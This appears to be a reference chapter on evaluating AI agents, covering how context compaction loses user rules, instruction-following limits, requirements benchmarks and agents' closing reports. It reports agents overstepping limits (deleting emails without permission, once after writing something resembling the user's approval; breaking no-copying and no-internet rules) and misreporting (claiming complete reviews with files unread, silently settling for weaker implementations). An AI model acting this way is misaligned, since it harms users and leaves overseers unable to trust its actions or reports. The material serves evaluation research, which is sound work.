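An agent that compacts its history usually continues from the summary alone, whereas a designer who turns the inbox instructions into a prototype can reread them. Compaction happens in the middle of a job, often with nobody watching, and can happen dozens of times in a long one. An evaluator has to check whether each summary keeps the user's rules and whether the agent follows them afterwards.

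### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the history reaches a set length. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation gave a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. OpenClaw compacts when the history comes within a set distance of the model's limit, normally 20,000 tokens, or when the model rejects a request as too long. Evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compacts at 90 percent of the context window by default. If the agent has a memory tool, the software first warns the model to save what it needs.

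The program then sends the history to a model with a prompt to summarise it. Anthropic's default prompt covers anything that would help to continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention the user's rules. Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default entirely, and the documentation's example covers only code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. OpenClaw uses a prompt called Pi, which Wang and colleagues reproduce. It has a section headed "Constraints & Preferences".

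Some of the history stays word for word. OpenClaw keeps the most recent 20,000 tokens by default, and Anthropic lets developers keep recent turns, but neither protects a rule given at the start of a long job. OpenAI's system may protect such a rule. A post in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes documentation saying that all the user's earlier messages stay verbatim, while an encrypted item replaces the model's messages and the results of its actions. OpenAI's sample output has this form, although its compaction guide says only that the new history can include some earlier items. Evaluators can't read the encrypted item, so they can judge it only by how the agent behaves afterwards.

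When the history grows too long again, most agents summarise the previous summary together with the newer material, because summarising the full history afresh would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Context Compaction Theory* that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. A rule omitted from one summary will also be missing from the next, unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

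OpenClaw now checks its own summaries for structure, unanswered requests and exact identifiers. If a summary still fails after further attempts, it uses the best attempt and warns the user that details may be missing. The documentation doesn't list standing rules among these checks.

### Deletions before and after compaction

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause a failure like Yue's. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The program compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens. A script then sent the agent messages such as "Keep going", none of which gave it permission to delete anything.

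The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost it (37 percent). Even without the rule, the agent deleted nothing in most sessions, probably because its task was still only to make suggestions. The effective sample is smaller than 100 because the sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases.

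Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already running the delete command, and eventually removed eight emails. So the missing rule explains much of the problem, but an agent can also break a rule it has just read.

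Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect with seven models and nine rules, such as never sending email outside the company. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, models broke one in 30 percent of episodes, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three LLM judges checked whether the rule was still present in 81 compacted histories. By majority vote, they found it in 18, and no agent broke it in those cases. It was missing from the other 63, and agents broke it in 40 percent of those.

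Chen also had three of the models act on each other's summaries. The agents broke rules in 7 to 13 percent of episodes when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary and in 33 to 93 percent when DeepSeek wrote it. GLM-5.1 itself broke rules in 53 percent of episodes when acting on DeepSeek's summaries. An evaluator therefore has to test an agent together with the model that writes its summaries.

The kind of rule mattered too. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules but by only 6 for rules such as not revealing a customer's social security number, which models often follow without being told. A safety test made up of obvious prohibitions could therefore miss most of the violations that compaction causes.

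### Measuring retention and compliance

ConPact, Wang and colleagues' test suite, measures the two effects separately. Retention is the share of side constraints that the summary still contains, as judged by GPT-5.4. (A person who labelled 50 summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's answers agreed with all of them.) Compliance is the share of cases in which a model then chooses the behaviour the rule requires.

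The compliance test offers two options, so a model can score about 50 percent without knowing the rule. Effective retention corrects for this:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) ÷ (compliance with the rule restated − compliance without the rule).

"Without the rule" means that the model reads the full history but the user never gave the rule. "Restated" means that the rule comes after the summary, immediately before the question. In one test, gpt-oss-120b used the Pi prompt to summarise histories of an agent using tools. Compliance was 46.1 percent without the rule, 60.7 percent after compaction and 98.4 percent with the rule restated, so

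effective retention = (60.7 − 46.1) ÷ (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 ÷ 52.3 = 0.28.

Most of the 72 percent shortfall existed before compaction, because the model often failed to apply a rule from 100,000 tokens back. When it read the full history with the rule in its original place, compliance was only 65.1 percent, which gives 0.36 in the same formula. An evaluator should report the result for the full history next to the result for the summary.

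Compaction can help a weaker model. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 45.7 percent of the time when given the full history and 59.8 percent when given a summary of it. The summary had lost most of the rules, but the ones it kept were much closer to the question.

### What affects whether a rule survives

The main experiments placed one of 15 rules in the first user message of each history. The histories were chats and records of agents using tools or doing research online. They contained about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

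| Method | Tool use | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the five most recent turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less informative tokens) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
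| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues report an overall retention of 17 percent, which is the average of these 24 results. The average rises to 23 percent without the two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary. Neither average is a good guide to any particular system, since the best system kept nearly every rule in research histories and almost none in chats.

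These losses were avoidable, as this reference uses the term. The summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories, or about 550 tokens long. A 20-word rule would take up about 5 percent of that.

Agents lost more rules when histories were longer. Retention was about 90 percent for tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily up to 100,000, although the summaries stayed about the same length. Agents also lost more rules that came early in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, 36 percent of rules in the first message of tool-use histories survived, compared with 57 percent in the middle and 80 percent in the last message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end. The effect of halving the histories fits that explanation, as retention rose by 23 percentage points for rules in the first message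 and by only 1 point for rules in the last.

Changing a rule's wording helped less. With the same model and prompt, a plainly stated rule survived 24 percent of the time. Adding "This is an important constraint" before the rule raised that to 38 percent, adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36 percent, and adding both raised it to 37 percent. Repeating a rule also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions. Repeating R4 (delete nothing until told to) late in the job would do more to preserve it than wording it more forcefully at the start.

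Summaries also lose more rules when they have to be shorter. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Fifteen words is an extreme limit, but even at 300 words 12 percent of the rules were lost, which is worrying if the user considers any of them non-negotiable.

### How a good task score can hide missing rules

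Salle and colleagues studied compaction in much longer jobs, using stronger models than most of those in ConPact. Their agents reproduced research papers, trained small language models, and rebuilt existing programs from a working copy and its documentation. The researchers tested compaction limits from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest limit, and about twice or less at the highest.

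The limit made no measurable difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse with more frequent compaction on one of the three benchmarks. Its average score for reproducing papers was 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 or more.

The summaries still lost rules, although the agents were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. The instructions for rebuilding programs prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything that wasn't an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Someone who checked 110 of the summaries found that the LLM judge's mistakes were mostly marking missing rules as kept, so the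 true losses are probably a little higher.

Some of the increase may come from the mix of models. Opus compacted much less often than the GPT models, so it contributed fewer of the later summaries. Its summaries also omitted fewer rules, an average of 0.51 of the three, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Task scores can stay high because an agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, but those files don't contain the rule against using the internet. Salle and colleagues call benchmarks where the agent's work is saved on disk "compaction-friendly". An inbox assistant would also score well on a test that counted only how much clutter it removed, even if the user had approved none of the deletions.

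A better score would also count violations. Salle and colleagues regraded two of the benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however often the agent had compacted. The stricter score fell from 0.03 below average with no compactions to 0.28 below with 32 or more. This doesn't prove that compaction caused the violations, because longer runs have more compactions and also give the agent more chances to break a rule.

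### Why one study found 17 percent and another 81

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints that still applied when a compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81 percent of them, or about 76 percent according to a second judge. This seems to contradict ConPact's figure of 17 percent.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions described a feature to build, and the summaries lost only 6.2 percent of those. They lost 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. ConPact tests only side constraints. If the coding sessions had contained only working instructions and scope exclusions, the summaries would have kept about 64 percent of the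 constraints.

That still leaves a large gap. Wang and colleagues placed each rule once, at the start of a history that had usually moved on to other subjects, and their judge counted a rule as kept only if the summary stated it. In the coding sessions, constraints could appear anywhere before the compaction and had to bear on the current task, and the summary only had to clearly imply them. But unrelated material can't explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real software projects, in records of agents working on the same problem throughout, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

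The choice of model and prompt probably accounts for much of the rest. The real sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while most of the ConPact results come from small open models or methods that don't write a summary. Neither figure can predict how likely an inbox assistant is to keep R4. The 81 percent is too high because R4 isn't a feature, and the 17 percent is probably too low for a current commercial agent.

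### Whether missing rules lead to cheating

Forgetting the rules explains little of Claude Opus 4.6's cheating on these tasks. It broke a rule in 12 runs of the two main program-rebuilding tasks, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps.

Salle and colleagues say the same of their runs in general in their main text, but their appendix shows a different pattern for the GPT models. Of the 21 runs in which GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.3-Codex broke a rule, only 1 broke it before the first compaction. In 15 of the 18 later cases that the judge could classify, the latest summary had omitted the rule in question. This is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations, because at these models' average omission rates, about 13 or 14 of the 18 would have followed such a summary by chance.

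Salle and colleagues then checked whether agents broke rules after each compaction, excluding runs that had already broken one. Agents broke a rule in 0.6 percent of cases when the summary had omitted it (23 of 3,940) and in 0.3 percent when the summary had kept it (3 of 1,040). In the real coding sessions, they violated 29 percent of omitted constraints that came up again and 19 percent of preserved ones. Both differences suggest that compaction has an effect, but both could easily be due to chance.

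These results are compatible with the inbox experiment. Wang and colleagues made the agent likely to delete emails unless something stopped it, and Chen asked for the prohibited action directly. In ordinary work, an agent may have no occasion to break a rule it has lost. Half of the constraints omitted in the coding sessions never came up again. An evaluator should therefore give the agent a realistic opportunity to break the rule after compaction, because a run without violations may only mean that the rule never applied.

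### What theory can guarantee

An evaluator also needs to know whether any summary of a given length could have kept what the agent needed. Tirmazi and colleagues answer this by treating compaction as a game in which a summariser reads the history and writes a message of limited length. The agent then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone.

This is the same as a well-studied problem called one-way communication, in which Alice sends Bob a single message before learning what Bob will be asked. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest budget that lets a summariser keep its error below a chosen level equals the length of the shortest message that lets Bob do the same. Results about one-way communication therefore apply to compaction.

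Suppose the history contains N items and the user may later ask whether a particular item was among them. If the agent must recognise every item that was there, and may wrongly accept a share ε of those that weren't, the summary needs at least

N × log₂(1/ε) bits.

For 15,000 items and an error of 1 percent, this is about 100,000 bits, or 12,500 characters of ordinary text. If the inbox instructions listed 15,000 unrelated senders whose mail the assistant must never suggest deleting, no summary much shorter than 12,500 characters could preserve the list reliably. Losing part of it would be a forced omission, so the list would belong in a file.

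Tirmazi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 summarise a list of 15,000 web addresses. They told the model that it would later have to say whether a given address was on the list, and set no length limit in the prompt. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits and described the general kinds of address on the list, such as fake banking pages and sports sites. Using the summaries, the model was wrong between 50 and 56 percent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 2 percent when it had the full list. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is on a list, would have been wrong about a third of the time.

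The experiment tested one system on one artificial task, but it revealed two separate faults in the summary, which was far too short for the task and used its space poorly. A summary of a long list of part numbers or error codes could have the same faults.

The theory also shows that keeping selected items can take more space than writing a new message. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each 10 bits long, and the agent has to know exactly which are present. A new message can mark each item as present or absent with one bit, using 1,024 bits in total. A method that can only keep whole items needs room for all of them, or 10,240 bits. A knapsack ceiling can therefore be too low even if no single unit has a shorter wording.

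A lower limit from the theory applies to every summariser. It also holds after many compactions, because later ones can only discard more. But the theory doesn't show how quickly errors build up with each compaction, and it doesn't guarantee that a language model can reach the limit, even when some method could. The theorem also doesn't cover someone who reads the summary first and then asks about what is missing. These limits hardly affect most standing rules, which take only a sentence to state.

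### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues added to Anthropic's prompt an instruction to preserve every constraint that should govern future responses. In chats, retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is a big improvement for one added instruction, but the summaries still omitted most of the rules.

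A more effective approach is to store the rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues built an extractor, a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing rule to a list. The program attaches the list after every summary. This kept between 90 and 95 percent of the rules in all three kinds of history and raised compliance from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. The method took at most 13 seconds of processing for a history of 100,000 tokens.

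The test was fairly easy because, in the default setting, every rule began "For the rest of this session", and the extractor's prompt tells it to look for instructions that persist. Yue's order to wait contained no such phrase. Rules about actions, the category that includes R4, were the hardest to extract, and about 17 percent of them were lost in chats. The extractor also reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a document the agent opened. Retention doesn't show whether the list fills up with instructions meant to apply only once, or with rules the user has since withdrawn, so an evaluator should check for both.

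Chen attached known rules directly after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and recorded no violations. The inbox experiment had 13 sessions with deletions, but it was a more demanding test. Its agent went on working through hundreds of emails, while Chen's agents responded to one request with one action. Chen's method also assumes that someone has already identified the rules.

When developers know a rule in advance, they can put it where compaction won't alter it. In tests with three models, Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, the fixed instructions that a program sends with every request. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule came from the user. Some agents also have a file for standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenClaw can reinsert parts of a similar file after compaction, but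 only if someone turns that option on.

Salle and colleagues tested saving the full history to a file, with a note in each summary giving the file's location. This didn't improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's average score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the file helped agents follow the rules, but there is reason to doubt it, because an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no reason to look for it. The file is more useful to an evaluator, who can compare it with the summary. It would also suit a long list that the agent knows it has to consult.

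Compacting earlier gives the summariser less to read each time. Anthropic's cookbook for developers suggests compacting at natural breaks, such as after a certain number of support tickets. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often. If each compaction independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. Wang and colleagues tested single compactions, so their results don't show the best balance between shorter inputs and fewer compactions.

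Using a cheaper model to write the summaries can also hurt performance on the task itself. When Salle and colleagues gave that job to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4's average score for reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. Because the summariser mattered so much in Chen's tests, an evaluator should repeat the rule checks whenever a developer switches summarisers.

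Current models may keep rules better than these results suggest. Opus 4.6 dropped far fewer rules than the GPT models in the same study, and none of the tests of side constraints included a model as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6. GACC-Bench included GPT-6.1-Sol, but it tested how models answered questions, not whether they obeyed rules. Anyone choosing an agent today would have to test it directly by putting a rule in the first message, running the job through several compactions, and giving the agent a chance to break the rule after each one.

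It is safer not to rely on the agent's memory for a rule as important as R4. In Wang and colleagues' mailbox, the delete command ran as soon as the agent used it. If the mail program had required the user to approve each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without permission, even after forgetting the rule. This kind of safeguard works for rules that ordinary software can check, such as a spending limit or a ban on writing to certain folders. It doesn't help with an instruction like "only suggest emails I'm unlikely to need", which the agent has to remember and interpret.

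## Judging agents that build from long requirements documents

An agent that builds software from a requirements document can usually reread the document at any time, so compaction isn't the only reason it might miss a requirement. Agents with the full text still meet only some of the requirements. The evaluator has to compare the requirements with what the agent built, and compare both with what the agent told the user.

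### How many instructions a model can follow at once

A document can fit easily in the context window and still contain more requirements than a model will follow. In IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 20 models had to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best model included 68 percent of the words when given 500, and that most errors at high counts were omissions. With 150 to 200 words to include, models missed words late in the list noticeably more often than early ones.

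Those models are now old, but tests from 2026 show the same decline. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small older model, lists of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, and used a program to check 642,430 replacements. The model could handle about 37 rules while getting 95 percent of the replacements right, but only about 18 when the text was most densely packed with words to replace. Kutomanov also describes a test by Eliav with between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule.

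A model can follow most instructions and still rarely follow all of them. If it follows each of n instructions with probability p, and the failures are independent, then

chance of following all n = pⁿ.

If an agent has a 95 percent chance of following each of 37 instructions, independently of the others, its chance of following all of them is about 15 percent. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by giving the same writing tasks with up to ten added instructions, such as avoiding commas or using a certain number of bullet points. In one comparison, 57.4 percent of answers followed all the instructions when there were five, and 21.3 percent did when there were ten. Under the same assumption of independence, the chance of following each instruction would have fallen only from 89 to 86 percent, so most of the drop comes from having more instructions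 to get right.

Those figures come from a program that checked each instruction. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, it passed 81.5 percent of those with five instructions and 65.7 percent of those with ten. At least 44 percent of the ten-instruction answers therefore contained a violation that the judge missed. A newer judge might do better, but a program counts commas and bullet points exactly, so an evaluator should use a program wherever a requirement allows it.

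Instructions can also be hard to satisfy together, as when a user asks for three detailed examples in under 50 words. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) that such tension is an important reason for the decline. It can't be the only one, because Harada and colleagues used only compatible instructions.

Real instructions for agents are longer and more varied. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30 percent of the instructions, according to Kutomanov. But all of these tests measure how well a model follows instructions in a response. A coding agent works in many steps and can return to the document after each one, so one might expect it to do better.

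### High scores and few complete deliveries

In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with PACE-Bench, a set of 43 tasks from a company's development records. Each agent received a requirements document and an existing codebase to change. The changes the company originally accepted had a median size of 1,465 lines across 15 files.

To write the criteria, one automated pass extracted the required behaviour from the document without seeing the code, and another listed the changes in the accepted code without guessing their purpose. The team compared the two lists so that incidental features of the accepted code didn't become requirements. Experts in each area of the business then revised or removed 56 items, leaving 750 criteria, about 17 per task. The agents never saw the criteria.

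Each criterion has a weight, fixed before the agents ran, that reflects how directly someone can verify it and how much it matters to the business. PaperBench's weights, by contrast, are for importance alone. A PACE-Bench score is therefore not purely a measure of how well an agent followed the company's priorities. The formula is

score = 100 × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the agent met it, 0.5 if the agent met it partly and 0 if it is missing. A delivery counts as complete if it scores at least 95 and no criterion is missing.

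The inbox example shows why the second condition is needed. R7 is background, so an agent building the assistant has six requirements to implement, with a total weight of 35. An assistant that does everything except wait for approval before deleting (R4) would score 26/35, or 74 out of 100. If it waited for approval to delete a single email but not a batch, R4 would count as partly met and the score would rise to 87, even though the assistant could still empty the inbox.

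| Model | Mean score | Complete deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.1 | 14.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.8 | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 66.7 | 7.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 63.1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.0 | 9.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52.1 | 2.3% |

The best model completed only six of the 43 tasks. It also completed six when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead of the common test software, but its mean score was slightly lower. Mean scores are a poor guide to completeness in the middle of the table, where Kimi had a higher mean than DeepSeek but completed two tasks to DeepSeek's four. These counts are too small to rank the models. The newest models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable, were not tested and may do better.

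Two kinds of gap accounted for 72 percent of the lost weight: required behaviour that the agent had only partly written, and components it had written but not connected to the rest of the system. An inbox assistant would have the second kind of gap if it had a working approval screen that the delete command never calls. Someone looking through the code for evidence of R4 would find it, but the rule would have no effect.

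The same agent also met different requirements on different attempts. When Qwen3.7-Max did every task three times, its mean scores ranged only from 65.4 to 66.7. But it fully met 68.4 percent of the criteria in at least one run and only 33.2 percent in all three. An evaluator who tests an agent once can't tell whether it will meet a particular requirement next time.

### Testing the evaluator

An automated evaluator produces the scores in three stages. Fixed checks first reject clear violations of explicit constraints. A search then collects the relevant code and its connections to the rest of the program. Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 judges each condition without seeing the weights, citing evidence for each verdict, and a fixed rule turns the verdicts into a score.

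Liu and colleagues tested the evaluator with code whose score they could predict. The changes that the company had accepted should score close to 100, and they averaged 98.35. They fell short on 14 of the 750 criteria, and experts confirmed that the accepted code really did omit those details. There were also four kinds of code that should score close to zero:

- no changes at all, which scored 0
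- unrelated changes to the same codebase, which scored 0
- changes written for a different task, which scored 0
- code with the expected names in the right places but nothing inside them, which scored 4.03.

The last control is the most informative, because it shows that an agent can't raise its score much by using the document's vocabulary. But none of the four resembles the most common failures, in which the code implements most of a requirement, or implements all of it but isn't connected to the rest of the program. An evaluator could add such near misses by disconnecting one component of an accepted solution and checking that the score falls.

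Three technical reviewers also checked all 750 verdicts on one model's code. The evaluator agreed with their consensus on 95.2 percent, compared with 78 percent for a judge that searched the code on its own. These figures are probably biased toward the evaluator, because the reviewers could see its verdicts and evidence, which may have influenced their judgments.

### Requirements that the document only implies

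In PACE-Bench, the correlation between a document's length and the average score was only 0.083, and the number of criteria and the size of the accepted change were also weakly related to scores. With only 43 tasks, length could still have a moderate effect in either direction. The result is compatible with the tests of instruction counts, because those tests added rules to the same task, while the tasks in PACE-Bench differ in many other ways.

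Scores were more closely related to how much the agent had to infer. The eight models averaged 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria were implied rather than stated, and 56.8 on tasks where more than half were implied. The correlation was −0.41 and was negative for every model. But Liu and colleagues examined twelve possible explanations, and after correction for that number, the p-value was 0.076, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Tasks with many implied requirements may also be harder for other reasons.

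One experiment gives some support to the idea that stating more helps. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 participants used ChatGPT-4o to write a small program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether resources would cover a set of requests. A third of them started straight away, and another third first filled in a short template covering goals, inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest first filled in a longer template that also asked what must always hold, what must never happen, and how to handle unusual cases and ties.

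Each program was then run against 33 hidden tests. On average, programs failed 21.5 tests without a template, 19.7 with the short one and 11.4 with the long one. The biggest improvement was in tests of what must always hold, where the failure rate fell from 93 to 31 percent. The long template made people think harder as well as write more, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Programs made with the long template were still unreliable, since only one of the 24 people who used it produced a program that passed every test.

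Much of what participants wrote never reached the model. In their prompts, those with the long template mentioned 60 percent of the elements they had specified, and those with the short one mentioned 45 percent. These figures are approximate, because the labelling model's labels for the prompts matched human labels only 75 percent of the time. Participants who carried over more had fewer failures, 14.1 compared with 19.5, but the difference wasn't significant after adjusting for other factors. An evaluator should still read the prompts before blaming an agent for an omission, because the person may have shortened the specification first.

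The long template also affected people's confidence. Participants without a template overestimated their programs' pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated theirs by about 22. Writing down what could go wrong seems to have given them specific reasons for doubt.

### Settling for a choice that doesn't meet the requirement

Agents also miss requirements they have read and understood. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes cases where an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The paper calls this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough.

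In one case, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to extend a program that converts data into objects. If some fields failed to convert, a method called refine had to repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had converted successfully. The model first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It then decided to merge all the new data with the old, partly to keep an error message that the task didn't require. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The new data could now overwrite fields that had already converted, and the program failed two of its 69 tests.

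Wang and Zhang distinguish four types of reason. An agent building the inbox assistant might use them as follows.

| Type of reason | How it might weaken the inbox instructions |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting the requirement | "Delete" means permanent deletion, so moving emails to the trash needs no approval |
| Narrowing its scope | The bank never sends newsletters, so the newsletter filter needn't check for its mail |
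| Lowering the standard | Sorting emails alphabetically by sender is close enough to grouping them |
| Seeing a conflict | Waiting for approval slows down the tidying, so small deletions can go ahead |

Asking an agent to review its own work may not help, because it has already accepted its reason for departing from a requirement. Wang and Zhang instead interrupt the agent just before it writes code. They send a message that appears to come from the people who wrote the task and may revise it, asking where the agent decided it could depart from a stated requirement. This lets the agent report a choice without admitting a mistake. In the next message, they retract the pretence, say the task hasn't changed, and ask the agent to check each reported choice against it.

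GPT-5.6-Luna reported considering a weaker choice in 61 of 113 long coding tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105. Two AI models labelled the reports, and an author settled disagreements. Because the counts include cases where the agent was still undecided, they don't measure how often agents would have delivered the weaker choice.

The method raised GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate from 44.3 to 50.2 percent, and raised pass rates across three models by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The framing of the question appears to matter. In single runs, GPT-5.6-Luna passed 49.6 percent of tasks with the full method, 43.4 percent when asked the same question without the role, and 44.2 percent when asked to look for mistakes in its plan. The unmodified agent's results varied by about 3 points between runs, so this comparison is only suggestive.

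### Standing instructions in real projects

Many software projects have a file of standing instructions that coding agents load at the start of every session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents follow these instructions, using 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in 268 public projects. For each instruction whose effect should be visible in the files, they had a model write a small program to test for that effect. They could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant change.

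Agents followed the average instruction 59.8 percent of the time, but the median was 100 percent. The two figures differ so much because agents followed most instructions either always or never. They followed 54.4 percent of instructions in every relevant change, 37.3 percent in none, and 8.3 percent in some but not all. The average alone could therefore mislead a user into expecting each instruction to work most of the time.

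Small samples explain some of this pattern, since a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change and could score only 0 or 100 percent. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86 percent were still at one extreme or the other. Faulty checks are a more serious concern. Someone who inspected 94 of the testing programs found that only 71.3 percent checked what the instruction said. A common fault was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as the requirement itself. A program with this fault would fail almost every change, so an instruction could look ignored even if agents had followed it.

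The method also can't test rules such as R4. Voria and colleagues excluded instructions that leave no trace in the files, such as running a particular check before finishing. The finished files can't show whether an agent asked for permission first, so an evaluator needs a record of its actions.

### What agents say about unfinished work

A user who knows about a gap in an agent's work can work around it or send the work back. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents disclose such gaps. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set fitted in the context windows of the eight commercial models. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

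In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It claimed the review was complete in 52.8 percent of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and admitted it in 19.6 percent. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see what the agents would miss.

| Outcome | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
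| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that admitted gaps in their review missed the most defects, so their honesty was not a sign of better work, but it let readers know to look further. In one review of 240 mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 5 said which 74 it had read line by line and called a group of 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

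A security audit by GPT-5.6-terra shows how an agent can mislead without making a false claim. The agent opened 75 of the 100 files. Its report listed the areas it had covered, including "every registered HTTP route", but never mentioned the other 25 files. It found only two of the four planted defects, though it had read all four files containing them, so opening the rest might not have revealed the other two. But the user wasn't told that 25 files were unopened, which would have been a reason to check them.

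Smyth and colleagues also tested six of the models under two conditions, requiring them to delegate parts of the review to other agents or forbidding it. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81 to 94 percent. Users would still be better off with delegation overall, because the total number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183.

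The researchers made the five scenarios demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates won't apply to every job. The scenarios also involve reading rather than building. But an agent that builds from a requirements document writes the same kind of closing report, and an evaluator can check it the same way, by comparing each claim with a record of what the agent did.

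### Classifying each gap

When an agent doesn't fully deliver a requirement, the evaluator has to decide whether the budget forced the gap and whether the agent disclosed it. The budget may be time, money or steps. If an agent chose to stop with budget left, most of its gaps were avoidable. The commercial models' reviews left files unread, which was avoidable because there was room to read them and every run ended on its own.

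An agent can also be forced to leave a gap because it lacked access to a system it needed, or because two requirements contradicted each other. The evaluator should test such explanations instead of accepting them, since "the requirements conflict" is also one of the four reasons Wang and Zhang give for settling for less.

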